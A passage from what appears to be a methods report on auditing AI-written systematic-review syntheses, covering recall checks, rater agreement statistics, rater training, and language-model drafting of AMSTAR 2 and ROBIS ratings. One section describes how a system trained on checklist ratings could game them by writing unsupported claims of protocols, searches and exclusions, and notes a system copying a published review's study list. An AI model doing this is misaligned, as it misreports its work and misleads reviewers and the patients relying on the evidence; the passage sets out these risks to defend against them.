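Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism toward weak studies. They cite DeepSeek V3, which was right on 92% of questions where every study agreed with the reviewers' answer, but only 41% where none did. This comparison is partly circular because they counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 gave the reviewers' answer after reading that study alone. The 92% therefore covers questions where the model had already reached the reviewers' answer from each study separately.

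A model can disagree with the reviewers without its conclusion being biased. For example, a model that answered "no difference" when the reviewers chose "uncertain effect" was marked wrong, though the distinction would change few patients' treatment. The models also had less information than the reviewers, because the researchers could supply the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and used abstracts for the rest.

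The study dates from May 2025, and the models it tested are now several generations old, so the 37% is a poor estimate of how often current systems go wrong. But its method is useful for an audit. A rater can assign the synthesis's conclusion to one of the five answers, do the same for an independent review of the question, and compare them. Suppose a synthesis concludes that balance classes reduce falls, but an independent review concludes that the effect is uncertain. The rater should first check whether the two include the same studies. If they do, the synthesis may be overconfident. ROBIS question C might not reveal this, because it only covers whether results were emphasized on the basis of their statistical significance.

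### Training a system to pass the checklist

A rating also becomes less informative if developers train their systems to earn it. Suppose a developer has a language model rate every draft with AMSTAR 2 and rewards the system for high ratings. The sentence "two reviewers independently screened all records" takes almost no work to write, and it earns the same reward whether or not anyone did the screening. The system could therefore learn to write excellent methods sections without getting better at finding studies, and the developer might never notice because the ratings would keep improving.

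The one-page synthesis in the previous section shows how far this could go. It had nine studies and five critical flaws, and a system could remove all five by adding text:

- Item 2: a statement that a written protocol set out the question, search, criteria and appraisal in advance.
- Item 4: two bibliographic databases, some keywords, and a claim that the search had no language or date limits.
- Item 7: a dozen real papers on balance training, described as read and rejected.
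- Item 9: a table of plausible judgements on concealment, blinding, confounding and selection bias.
- Item 13: a sentence warning that poor blinding may have exaggerated the benefit.

With similar additions for the non-critical items, a rater who believed the text would raise the rating from critically low to high, even though the synthesis would still include only seven trials, compared with 14 in the human review. The example shows that the checklist can be gamed, but not that training would produce this behaviour.

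The best defence is to give credit only for what an independent record supports. If the log contains no search of the databases named in the text, the answer to item 4 is "no", however good the description. The rater can check the list of exclusions by opening a sample of the excluded papers. If the reasons given for six of 30 exclusions are false, checking five at random will catch at least one about 70% of the time.

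Records are more useful for checking some items than others. A log can show that an agent opened a trial report, but not that it judged the allocation concealment correctly, so a rater has to check some of the item 9 judgements against the reports. A system could also learn to produce accurate records that look impressive without making the synthesis more complete, for example by running 40 near-identical searches or opening 100 papers it never uses. A direct measure of completeness is harder to game, provided the system hasn't seen the answers.

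### Comparing the synthesis with a known list

An auditor can measure completeness by comparing the studies in the synthesis with a list from an independent source, usually the included studies of a recent systematic review on the same question. The auditor first removes from this list any study that doesn't meet the synthesis's stated criteria or that appeared after its search, then looks for each remaining study in the synthesis. The auditor should match trials rather than papers, because one trial can produce several papers. Most of this is clerical, so non-experts could probably do it once someone has chosen the list.

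If the synthesis includes 9 of 12 known studies, its estimated recall is 75%. With so few studies the estimate is imprecise. One common 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of known studies and *z* is 1.96. For 9 out of 12, it runs from about 47% to 91%.

| Known studies found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
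|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 42% | 19–68% |
| 9 of 12 | 75% | 47–91% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60–86% |

A short list can therefore show that a synthesis is very incomplete, but not that it is complete. Even a synthesis that includes all 12 studies on a list could be missing almost a quarter of the literature. The interval treats the known studies as a random sample of all the eligible ones. If the list contains every eligible study, recall is exactly 75% and no interval is needed.

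Real lists are rarely random samples, because well-known studies are both more likely to be on them and easier to find. Suppose there are 20 eligible trials, and the list contains the 12 most prominent. A system that finds 11 of those 12 but only two of the other eight appears to have 92% recall, but its true recall is 65%. Ewald and colleagues (2022) examined 265 references that were in the databases but that searches had missed, and identified some features that make studies hard to find. Of the missed references, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of those the searches found, and 28% dated from before 1991, compared with 17%.

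Margaret Foster, a librarian at Texas A&M University, says in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that AI tools without access to all the databases give a "false sense that everything has been searched." A reader couldn't tell from a list of freely available papers that some databases had been missed.

In the largest check of this kind, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as search queries and found an average recall of 95.0%. Their choice of studies may have affected this figure, because they counted only the 7,532 included studies with a working DOI, a permanent identifier that older and unpublished studies often lack. Four of the eight researchers work for Elicit, which sells AI review software, and the other four work for Pfizer.

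They also tested later stages on smaller sets of reviews. The workflow kept 96.9% of eligible studies when screening abstracts and 99.5% when screening full texts. If these rates applied to a single review, it would keep 0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995, or about 92%, of its eligible studies. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) report less favourable results in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*. They had GPT-5 and the screening program ASReview rank abstracts for several Cochrane reviews, and both ranked some included studies so low that the researchers recommend that people still read every abstract.

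A system can also find the published review and copy its list, as Grok did in the test in the previous section, which would give it 100% recall against that list. The auditor can search the log for the review's title, or test the system on eligible trials that appeared after the review.

Even with an honestly obtained score of 100%, a synthesis can be incomplete if the list it is checked against is incomplete. If all 114 studies in the otto-SR test were available to the original reviewers, a synthesis could match their list of 64 and still miss the other 50. Combining lists from two or three independent reviews reduces this problem, though reviewers who search the same databases tend to miss the same trials.

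Finally, recall gives every study equal weight. If the 12 known trials have 4,000 participants in total and the nine that the synthesis found have 1,500, the synthesis has found 75% of the trials but only 38% of the participants. The auditor should look at the size and results of the three missing trials before deciding whether the omission matters.

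## How well raters agree, and how novices compare with experts

The examples so far have had a single rater whose answers were correct. In practice, two people who rate the same review often disagree, so a rating can depend on who did it. When two raters answer an item differently, at least one of them is wrong, but raters who agree may also be wrong because they share a misunderstanding.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

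Percentage agreement is the share of reviews to which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If nearly every review fails an item, two raters who answer "no" out of habit will agree most of the time. Kappa and AC1 correct for this with the same formula,

(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate *p*ₑ. For an item with two possible answers, kappa uses

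*p*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the shares of reviews to which each rater answers "yes". AC1, introduced by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses

*p*ₑ = 2*m*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the average of *a*₁ and *a*₂.

Suppose two raters each answer "yes" for 5 of 100 reviews, but never for the same ones. Both answer "no" for the other 90, so they agree on 90 reviews. For kappa, *p*ₑ is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. For AC1, *p*ₑ is 0.095, so AC1 is about 0.89. The table compares this with two raters who also agree on 90 reviews but answer "yes" half the time.

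| Answers on 100 reviews | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater says "yes" to 5, with none in common | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Each rater says "yes" to 50, with 45 in common | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Kappa is more useful to an auditor who wants to pick out a few good syntheses, because it reflects the fact that the first pair of raters never agreed that a synthesis was good. The percentage or AC1 is more useful for estimating how often a second rater would change an answer. The gap between AC1 and kappa is 0.94 in the first row and zero in the second, so no fixed conversion between them can work. Lunny and colleagues nevertheless use one to convert figures from another study, saying that AC1 is typically 0.10 to 0.20 higher than kappa.

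Real ratings show the same effect. *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers* (Pieper, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) compared all ten possible pairs of five raters who had applied the original AMSTAR to 16 reviews in occupational health. Agreement ranged from 82% to 98%, while kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.69. Kappa could not be calculated for the item on describing the included studies, because in every pair at least one rater answered "yes" for all 16 reviews.

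Many AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS items have more than two possible answers. Weighted kappa and AC2, the weighted version of AC1, count close answers, such as "yes" and "partial yes", as partial agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters, counts them as disagreement. Researchers commonly call values of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They use the same labels for all these statistics, so "substantial agreement" can mean different things in different studies.

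### How much experienced raters agree

When Shea and colleagues introduced AMSTAR 2, three pairs of raters applied it to 54 reviews. Of the 50 kappas for individual items, 46 were moderate or better. The pair who had helped develop the tool agreed no more closely than the others, who were experienced at appraising reviews. Pantoja, Suclupe and colleagues reported a similar result in *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR-2 in a review of systematic reviews*. They worked in pairs on 38 reviews about preventing harm in intensive care and agreed on 77.6% of answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.65. Percentage agreement was higher on non-critical items than on critical ones (80.9% compared with 74.3%), but kappa was slightly lower (0.62 compared with 0.64).

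Agreement on the overall rating can be much worse. In *Comparison of AMSTAR 2 with ROBIS in systematic reviews*, Pieper, Puljak and colleagues had four raters apply both tools to 30 reviews that included randomised and non-randomised studies. The final Fleiss' kappa, as quoted by Perry and colleagues, was 0.30 for the overall AMSTAR 2 rating (95% interval 0.17 to 0.43) and 0.28 for ROBIS (0.13 to 0.42). Fleiss' kappa is a harsh measure here because it counts one rater's "low" and another's "critically low" as complete disagreement. In interim results from 12 of the reviews, the median kappa for AMSTAR 2 items was 0.49. Agreement was slight or poor on items 4 (the search), 8 (describing the studies), 14 (heterogeneity) and 16 (conflicts of interest). Kappa for the four ROBIS domains ranged from 0.09 to 0.38.

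In *Quality and risk of bias appraisals of systematic reviews are inconsistent*, Gates and colleagues had two raters at each of three centres rate the same 30 reviews separately, then settle on joint answers. Agreement between individual raters was substantial or better on nine of the 16 AMSTAR 2 items and 12 of the 24 ROBIS questions. Agreement between the centres' joint answers reached that level on 12 AMSTAR 2 items but seven ROBIS questions.

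The overall ratings followed the same pattern. AC1 between centres ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 for AMSTAR 2 and from −0.21 to 0.56 for ROBIS. At the lowest value, two centres' ROBIS verdicts matched no better than chance, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval −0.55 to 0.13). One explanation is that each pair resolved its disagreements by adopting its own reading of the questions. If so, two colleagues who agree may still disagree with a team elsewhere.

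Perry and colleagues had three raters apply both tools to 31 reviews. Median agreement on the items was 0.61 for each tool, measured by AC1 or AC2. For ROBIS, agreement was 0.45 on the overall judgement and only 0.17 on domain 4. These figures may overstate the agreement to expect in an ordinary audit, partly because the raters discussed each batch of five reviews before starting the next.

They also treated "no information" as a missing answer, so disagreements about whether a review had reported something didn't count. At least one rater chose "no information" in 159 comparisons, but all three chose it in only ten of these. Raters of AI syntheses would probably have to decide whether to choose "no information" more often, since many AI syntheses say little about their methods.

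| Source | Raters and reviews | What the figure measures | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantoja and colleagues | Pairs, 38 reviews | Weighted kappa, all items | 0.65 | – |
| Perry and colleagues | 3 raters, 31 reviews | AC1 or AC2, median item | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gates and colleagues | 3 centres with 2 raters each, 30 reviews | AC1, overall rating, between centres | 0.58 to 0.74 | −0.21 to 0.56 |
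| Pieper and colleagues | 4 raters, 30 reviews | Fleiss' kappa, overall rating | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Agreement figures for AMSTAR 2 range from 0.30 to 0.74. They come from different statistics, and some describe single items while others describe the overall rating, so they don't contradict one another, and readers can't use them to tell which team was more consistent.

The choice of raters matters too. In the five-rater study of the original AMSTAR, kappa for the item on the search was 0.18 for two pairs of raters and 1.00 for another. A study with only two raters could therefore have found almost any level of agreement on that item. After rating all the reviews, the five raters met and agreed on final answers, overruling 10 to 38 of each rater's 176 original answers (6% to 22%). Experience did not guarantee agreement with the group, as the rater with the most years of experience had 34 answers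 overruled.

Raters may be more consistent with themselves than with each other. In *Measuring test-retest reliability (TRR) of AMSTAR provides moderate to perfect agreement*, seven raters repeated their AMSTAR ratings after about two years, and their new answers agreed moderately to perfectly with their old ones. Some disagreement between raters may therefore come from lasting differences in how they interpret the items. Written decision rules could reduce these differences.

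Agreement may also depend on the quality of the review. In *Evaluation of AMSTAR to assess the methodological quality of systematic reviews*, raters agreed more about better Cochrane reviews (correlation 0.62). For other reviews, agreement seemed lowest in the middle of the quality range, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.09). If the same is true of AI syntheses, raters will agree most about the very bad ones and least about the borderline ones, where a second opinion is most useful.

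### Novices compared with experts

*Agreement in the assessment of systematic reviews with the AMSTAR 2 tool*, by Martinez-Zapata, Niño de Guzman and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of novices and experts using AMSTAR 2. Several pairs, each with a novice and an expert methodologist, rated 19 reviews of blood transfusion, one pair per review. Kappa was above 0.80 for item 1 (the review question), but no higher than 0.20 for items 4 and 16. It was below zero for items 3 (choice of study designs), 5 (duplicate selection) and 7 (excluded studies). The researchers considered agreement reasonable overall and thought that training would improve it on specific items.

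With 19 reviews, only two disagreements can produce a kappa below zero. If the novices answered "yes" for only one review and the experts for only one other, they would agree on 17 of 19 and have a kappa of −0.06. Something like this may have happened on items 3 and 7, which most reviews fail, but the researchers published no percentages in their abstract. They also had no pairs of experts for comparison. Experienced raters disagree about items 4 and 16 too, so the low kappas don't show that the novices' inexperience caused the disagreements.

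In *Transforming evidence-based practice with crowdcare*, Downie and Pianta describe CrowdCARE, a free website that teaches clinicians to appraise research and share their ratings. Five trained novices and two experts used the original AMSTAR to rate 71 reviews, scoring each from 0 to 11. The novices' average score was within one point of the experts' agreed score for 87% of reviews, compared with 82% for an individual expert's score. The kappa between the novices' average and the experts' agreed score was 0.67.

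This comparison favours the novices because averaging five people's scores cancels some of their errors. A single novice might do considerably worse. Raters can also give the same total score while disagreeing on individual items. For example, if a novice fails a review only on its search and an expert fails it only on its conflicts of interest, both give it 10 out of 11. For 82% of reviews, the novices' combined answers matched the experts' on at least nine of the 11 items. That is good agreement for a total score, but two wrong answers on critical items are enough to move a review's AMSTAR 2 rating from high to critically low.

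Lunny and colleagues tested a larger group with more support. For their study of 200 reviews, they recruited 27 volunteers with some experience of systematic review methods through a Cochrane website. The volunteers studied training materials, attended or watched a meeting that went through an example, and rated at least three practice reviews. A senior rater checked the practice ratings and gave detailed feedback until each volunteer consistently followed the team's decision rules. The volunteers then worked alone, with random checks, and seven became checkers.

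The decision rules settled questions that the tools leave open. For instance, raters may answer an item on bias differently depending on which outcome they consider. Lunny and colleagues told volunteers to use the primary outcome named in the review. If the review named none, volunteers used the outcome from the sample size calculation or, failing that, the first outcome mentioned. For each answer, they also copied a supporting passage from the review, explained their reasoning and recorded whether the supporting text was clear, weak, contradicted elsewhere or absent.

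Agreement exceeded 70% on 21 of 28 items, after the team combined items that appear in both tools. The table compares the AMSTAR 2 results with those of two smaller studies.

| AMSTAR 2 item | Novice and expert, kappa (Martinez-Zapata and colleagues) | Three raters, AC1 or AC2 (Perry and colleagues) | Trained volunteers, agreement (Lunny and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | 0.81 to 1 | 0.69 | 61.6% |
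| 2. Protocol | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.93 | 77.1% |
| 3. Study designs | Below 0 | 0.55 | 88.1% |
| 4. Search | 0 to 0.20 | 0.66 | 59.4% |
| 5. Duplicate selection | Below 0 | 0.70 | 71.5% |
| 6. Duplicate extraction | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.60 | 64.8% |
| 7. Excluded studies | Below 0 | 0.97 | 84.8% |
| 8. Description of studies | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.39 | 71.5% |
| 9. Risk of bias | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.65 | 68.5% |
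| 10. Funding of studies | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.84 | 86.2% |
| 11. Meta-analysis | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.54 | 69.9% |
| 12. Effect of bias on result | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 73.2% |
| 13. Bias in interpretation | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.52 | 64.6% |
| 14. Heterogeneity | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.19 | 67.1% |
| 15. Publication bias | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.61 | 74.8% |
| 16. Conflicts of interest | 0 to 0.20 | 0.34 | 91.0% |

The studies differ on which items are difficult. Item 7 has the best agreement in Perry and colleagues' study but some of the worst in Martinez-Zapata and colleagues' study. Only three of the 31 reviews in Perry and colleagues' sample passed item 7, so similar ratings could produce both results. Item 1 has the highest kappa in the novice study but nearly the lowest percentage among the trained volunteers.

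The 12 items that Lunny and colleagues combined across AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS all had lower agreement than the 16 they reported separately. This may have more to do with how the team calculated agreement than with how difficult the items are. For example, the volunteers' agreement was 59.4% on the combined AMSTAR 2 item 4 and ROBIS question 2.1, which makes the search appear to be their weakest point. Agreement on the other ROBIS questions about the search (2.2 to 2.4) was between 80% and 92%, even though judging search terms seems harder than judging a list of databases.

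There are other reasons to treat the volunteers' results cautiously. Lunny and colleagues didn't correct their agreement percentages for chance, and they describe them as an upper bound on what users can expect in routine practice. They attribute the agreement partly to training and the required quotations, but had no untrained group for comparison. They also describe the second set of ratings in two ways, as earlier teams' published ratings and as checks by senior colleagues. A colleague who checks a completed form can see the volunteer's answer and supporting quotation, which makes agreement more likely than if the two had rated independently.

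The "novices" in this research were mostly junior methodologists, or clinicians and volunteers who had received training. None of these studies tested members of the public, and the raters assessed conventional systematic reviews, not AI syntheses. A lay rater without comparable training would probably do worse than these novices, but the studies can't show by how much.

### What training changes

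A small randomised experiment gives some idea of how much training can help. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) recruited four doctoral students in physical therapy who had never assessed risk of bias. The students used Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool for individual trials, which requires judgements similar to those behind AMSTAR 2 item 9. All four attended a one-hour lecture. Two also received detailed instructions and rated ten practice trials with feedback from an expert, for a total of about eight hours of training.

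Each pair then rated 56 trials on six kinds of bias. The researchers compared each pair's agreed answers with those of two experts, and also compared the two students' separate answers with each other.

| Weighted kappa, lowest to highest across six items | Lecture only | About eight hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Agreement between the two students | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

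The trained pair agreed with the experts more than the other pair did on all six items, but the difference was statistically significant only for allocation concealment and missing outcome data. With two students in each group, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of training from differences between the students. One of the two experts who supplied the reference answers also gave the feedback, so the trained students partly learned to rate as that expert did.

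On the item about blinding of outcome assessors, the two trained students agreed perfectly with each other (kappa 1.00) but often disagreed with the experts (kappa 0.41). An audit team that measures only agreement among its own raters would miss this kind of disagreement, so it should also have them rate some syntheses for which experts have already agreed on the answers.

Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues, in *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*, tested experienced teams with two tools for non-randomised studies. Seven reviewers from six centres rated the same publications before and after training and customised guidance. Agreement improved for most kinds of bias and for the overall judgement with both tools. Agreement on whether researchers had correctly classified which treatment people received fell from moderate to slight with one tool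 and from moderate to fair with the other. The study had no untrained group, so practice with the same publications may explain some of the improvement.

These studies suggest that detailed instructions, practice and feedback can make novices much more consistent and somewhat closer to experts. A lecture alone may achieve little. Neither study used AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS, so it is uncertain how much training would help in an audit.

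### Which items a non-expert can answer

Some items require little more than finding a statement. A rater can search a review for "funding" or "conflict of interest", or look for a sentence that says two people screened the studies. Other items require knowledge that the review doesn't supply. A rater can count the databases for item 4 without knowing whether they are the right ones for the topic, and can find a funnel plot for item 15 without being able to interpret it. The table sorts the items by what they mainly require, as inferred from their wording.

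| What the rater mainly needs | AMSTAR 2 | ROBIS |
|---|---|---|
| To find a statement | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 16 | 2.2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.5 |
| To read closely or compare documents | 2, 8 | 1.1, 1.3, 3.2, 4.2, C |
| To know the subject | 4 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, B |
| To know study design or statistics | 9, 11–15 | 3.3, 3.4, 4.1, 4.3–4.6, A |

Shea and colleagues say that raters sometimes need to know the subject to judge whether a review has defined its question adequately (item 1). This knowledge also helps them identify confounders in observational studies, which affects item 9.

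Martinez-Zapata and colleagues found that novices generally matched experts less closely on the items in the first row than on those about meta-analysis, although one might expect the opposite. Apart from item 1, kappa for the first-row items was 0.40 or lower, while it was between 0.41 and 0.60 for every item on meta-analysis. Chance and the skewed answers discussed earlier may explain some of this. Raters may also find the relevant sentence easily but not know whether it is sufficient, for example when two people screened the studies but the review doesn't mention consensus. A decision rule can settle such cases in advance, but is less able to tell a novice whether a method of meta-analysis was suitable.

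A non-expert could reasonably answer the items in the first two rows if they have decision rules and support each favourable answer with a quotation. But these rows include only two of the seven critical items, 2 and 7. An AI synthesis that fails both is rated critically low, but the rating of one that passes both depends on items that need an expert.

### How errors on single items change the overall rating

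A rater who gets most items right can often get the overall rating wrong, because one or two critical flaws determine it. Suppose a review has no critical flaws, and a rater has a 10% chance of wrongly marking a flaw on each of the seven critical items. If these errors are independent, the chance of making none is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the chance of marking at least one false critical flaw is 52%. The chance of marking exactly one is 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or 37%, which leaves 15% for two or more.

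| Chance of a false flaw on each critical item | No false flaws: high or moderate | One: low | Two or more: critically low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 10% | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| 15% | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| 20% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

These error rates are plausible. In the five-rater study of the original AMSTAR, the group overruled 6% of one rater's answers and 22% of another's. At those rates, the first rater would wrongly find at least one critical flaw in a flawless review about 34% of the time, and the second about 82% of the time. The comparison is rough because the group also overruled answers that were too lenient, and the original tool had no critical items.

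The same arithmetic may help explain why raters agree so little on the overall rating. Two independent raters with 10% error rates will agree on 82% of the critical items, but they will put a flawless review in the same overall class only about 39% of the time, even if high and moderate count as one class.

An AI synthesis without a meta-analysis has only five applicable critical items, so the risk of a false critical flaw is smaller. With a 10% error rate per item, a flawless synthesis would receive at least one false critical flaw 41% of the time and two or more 8% of the time.

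Random errors lower the ratings of good reviews more than they raise those of bad ones. Suppose a review with a meta-analysis has two real critical flaws, and the rater also has a 10% chance of missing each one. The review will still be rated critically low about 88% of the time, partly because a rater who misses a real flaw may wrongly report another. Some reviews in the lowest class may therefore be there because of rater error.

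In practice, raters' errors are unlikely to be independent. A strict rater will probably be strict on several items, so fewer reviews will have a single false flaw and more will have several. A ROBIS rater can discount a doubtful answer, but teams that rate a review as high risk whenever one domain is high risk have the same problem as AMSTAR 2 users.

An audit team can reduce false flaws by having a second person independently recheck every critical item that the first rater marked as flawed. If a flaw counts only when both people find it, the chance of a false flaw on each item falls from 10% to 1%, and a flawless review with a meta-analysis has only a 7% chance of being marked with any. But the chance of missing a real flaw rises from 10% to 19%.

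A majority vote among three independent raters reduces both kinds of error to 2.8% per item, but the vote still wrongly finds a critical flaw in 18% of flawless reviews. With five raters, as in the CrowdCARE test, that share is about 6%. Extra raters help much less when they all misread an item in the same way, so the team should first check its decision rules on a few reviews that experts have already rated.

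## Having a language model draft the ratings

Many audit teams don't have time for a second or third human rater. A language model can answer every AMSTAR 2 item in a minute or two, so a team could have a model draft the answers and a person check them. Whether this improves the ratings depends on how often the draft is wrong and how often the person notices the errors.

### From draft to final rating

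Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, used a prompt that suits this purpose. It contained about a page of instructions on the items, followed by the review. For each item, the model had to copy one to three relevant passages, explain its reasoning and then choose an answer. An audit team could build on that format as follows:

1. The team gives the model the synthesis, its supplements, any protocol or retrieval log, and the team's decision rules. The model answers each item with a quotation and a reason.
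2. Software searches the source documents for each quotation and flags any that it can't find.
3. A person reads each quotation in its original place, then accepts or corrects the answer.
4. A second person settles the items on which the first person and the model disagree. The team doesn't reveal which answer came from the model.
5. Software works out the overall rating from the final answers.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to item 6 because a review states that "two authors extracted the data". The team's decision rules also require consensus, which the review doesn't mention, so the first person changes the answer to "no" and the item goes to the second person.

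Software should do the last step, turning answers into judgements, because models often draw conclusions that contradict their own answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten models on RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for rating bias in trials. RoB 2 groups signalling questions into domains, as ROBIS does, but also has rules for turning the answers into judgements. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, broke those rules in 12% of its domain judgements, and the least consistent, Qwen3 32B, in 49%. Applying the rules in software improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. AMSTAR 2 also has a rule that software can apply, but ROBIS has none, so a person should make its domain and overall judgements.

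### What checking the quotations catches

The check is meant to catch invented support. Woelfle and colleagues' software found the closest match for each quotation and scored the similarity from 0 to 100%. It penalised added text twice as heavily as missing text, because added text is more likely to be invented. The median score was 99%, and many of the differences were harmless, such as a missing reference number.

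The prompt asked for at least one quotation per AMSTAR item, but the models supplied only about 0.6 on average, and three of the five sometimes quoted the instructions instead of the review. The software should therefore flag items with no quotation and search for quotations only in the source documents.

The software would pass a genuine quotation that doesn't answer the item or that leaves out contrary text. For item 5, on selecting studies, a model might quote "two reviewers independently assessed risk of bias", which describes a different step. For item 4, it might quote a sentence naming three databases but omit a line in the supplement that limits the search to English without giving a reason.

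Huang and colleagues tested models on 1,048 judgements about trials for which experts had marked the supporting sentences. Even when a model's quotation closely matched the experts' choice, its judgement was wrong 19% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. In a single run, one model did slightly worse when given only the experts' sentences (61% correct) than when given passages retrieved from the paper (64%). Isolated sentences may omit context needed for the judgement, which is a reason for the person to read each quotation in the paper.

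Many "no" answers have no quotation to check, because nothing in the review satisfies the item. If the model reports no list of excluded studies, the person checking has to look for one in the review and its supplements. For an AI synthesis, a quotation about the methods also needs a supporting entry in the retrieval log.

### Tests with AMSTAR, AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS

In results posted in April 2024, Woelfle and colleagues had language models apply the original 11-item AMSTAR to 112 reviews in paediatric surgery. Two surgeons had rated the same reviews separately, then agreed on final answers. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, matched the final answers on 74% of items, and the worst, GPT-3.5, on 53%. Each surgeon matched them on 89%, but this comparison favours the surgeons because the final answers came from their own ratings.

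The researchers then paired the first surgeon with each model, accepted the answers where the two agreed, and left the rest for the second surgeon. The first surgeon and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer on 70% of items, and 95% of those answers were right. For GPT-4, the figures were 73% and 91%.

In the published totals for Claude 3 Opus, the first surgeon and the model gave the same wrong answer on 39 of 1,199 items. If the second surgeon settled every dispute correctly, about 3% of the final answers would be wrong, compared with 11% for the first surgeon alone. The improvement comes from the model disagreeing with roughly 70% of the first surgeon's errors. However, the first surgeon was right in about three-quarters of all disputes, so the second surgeon would mostly be overruling the model.

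The surgeons never saw the models' answers, so the results support having a person and a model rate a review separately, but they don't show how well a person would correct a model's draft.

*Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews* (Forero, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen with human experts on 20 reviews, using both AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS. Gemini did best, with 70% accuracy on AMSTAR 2 and 58% on ROBIS. Some of the chatbots rated the risk of bias too low or confidence in the results too high.

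Yao, Ergun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the methodologic quality of systematic reviews using generative large language models*, found a more mixed pattern. They gave a customised version of GPT-4 the 16 AMSTAR 2 criteria and 114 urology reviews. It agreed with human ratings on about 75% of answers, but its strictness varied by item:

| AMSTAR 2 item | Reviews passed by people | Reviews passed by GPT-4 |
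|---|---|---|
| 5. Duplicate selection | 68% | 97% |
| 6. Duplicate extraction | 37% | 14% |
| 8. Description of studies | 61% | 26% |
| 11. Meta-analysis | 51% | 94% |
| 14. Heterogeneity | 76% | 76% |
| 15. Publication bias | 35% | 15% |

People and GPT-4 can pass a similar share of reviews but disagree about which ones pass. On item 14, they passed the same share but agreed on only 74% of the reviews.

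Yao and colleagues then gave GPT-4 step-by-step instructions for the seven critical items, modelled on the form the human raters had used. Agreement on those items rose from 77% to about 92%. The second test used the same reviews as the first, so results on new reviews may be worse. The model also had trouble with information in figures and supplements, which affected item 7.

GPT-4's overall rating was correct for 89% of the reviews with the simple prompt and 93% with the detailed one. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because few of the reviews were rated high or moderate, and a review with several critical flaws is still rated critically low if the model misses one of them.

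### Why yes-or-no items are easier

Models do best when the review states the answer in one place and the rater has few options. Guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no item but a fifth of the time on a ROBIS question, which has five possible answers. ROBIS also depends more on judgement and subject knowledge, such as knowing that a search for balance classes should include tai chi.

*Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality* (Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on a tool with 27 yes-or-no items. Three of the models had been fine-tuned (trained further) on 300 reviews that people had already rated. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did best, averaging 96.5% accuracy on 100 other reviews. When it rated the same set of reviews 60 times, its answers to 18 of the items never changed. An ordinary version of GPT-3.5 had been the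 worst model on AMSTAR in the paediatric surgery test. The fine-tuning and the simpler items may both have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate the effects of each.

Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, compared ratings by ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with published human ratings on four tools, including AMSTAR 2 for 28 sports science reviews. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 if all three ratings match, 0.92 if one differs and 1.58 if all three differ. The average for AMSTAR 2 was 0.70, so at least one rating differed on between 44% and 76% of the answers. Two simpler checklists averaged 0.25 and 0.17. The prompt may have caused some of the disagreement on AMSTAR 2, since it omitted the tool's "partial yes" answer and added one the tool doesn't have, "insufficient information".

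Even a yes-or-no item can be hard for a model if it combines several requirements. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) gave five models a 21-item checklist for studies that group people by how they change over time. One item required authors to report the size of every group in every statistical analysis they had tried. The models often answered "yes" after finding the sizes for a single analysis, while human raters answered "no".

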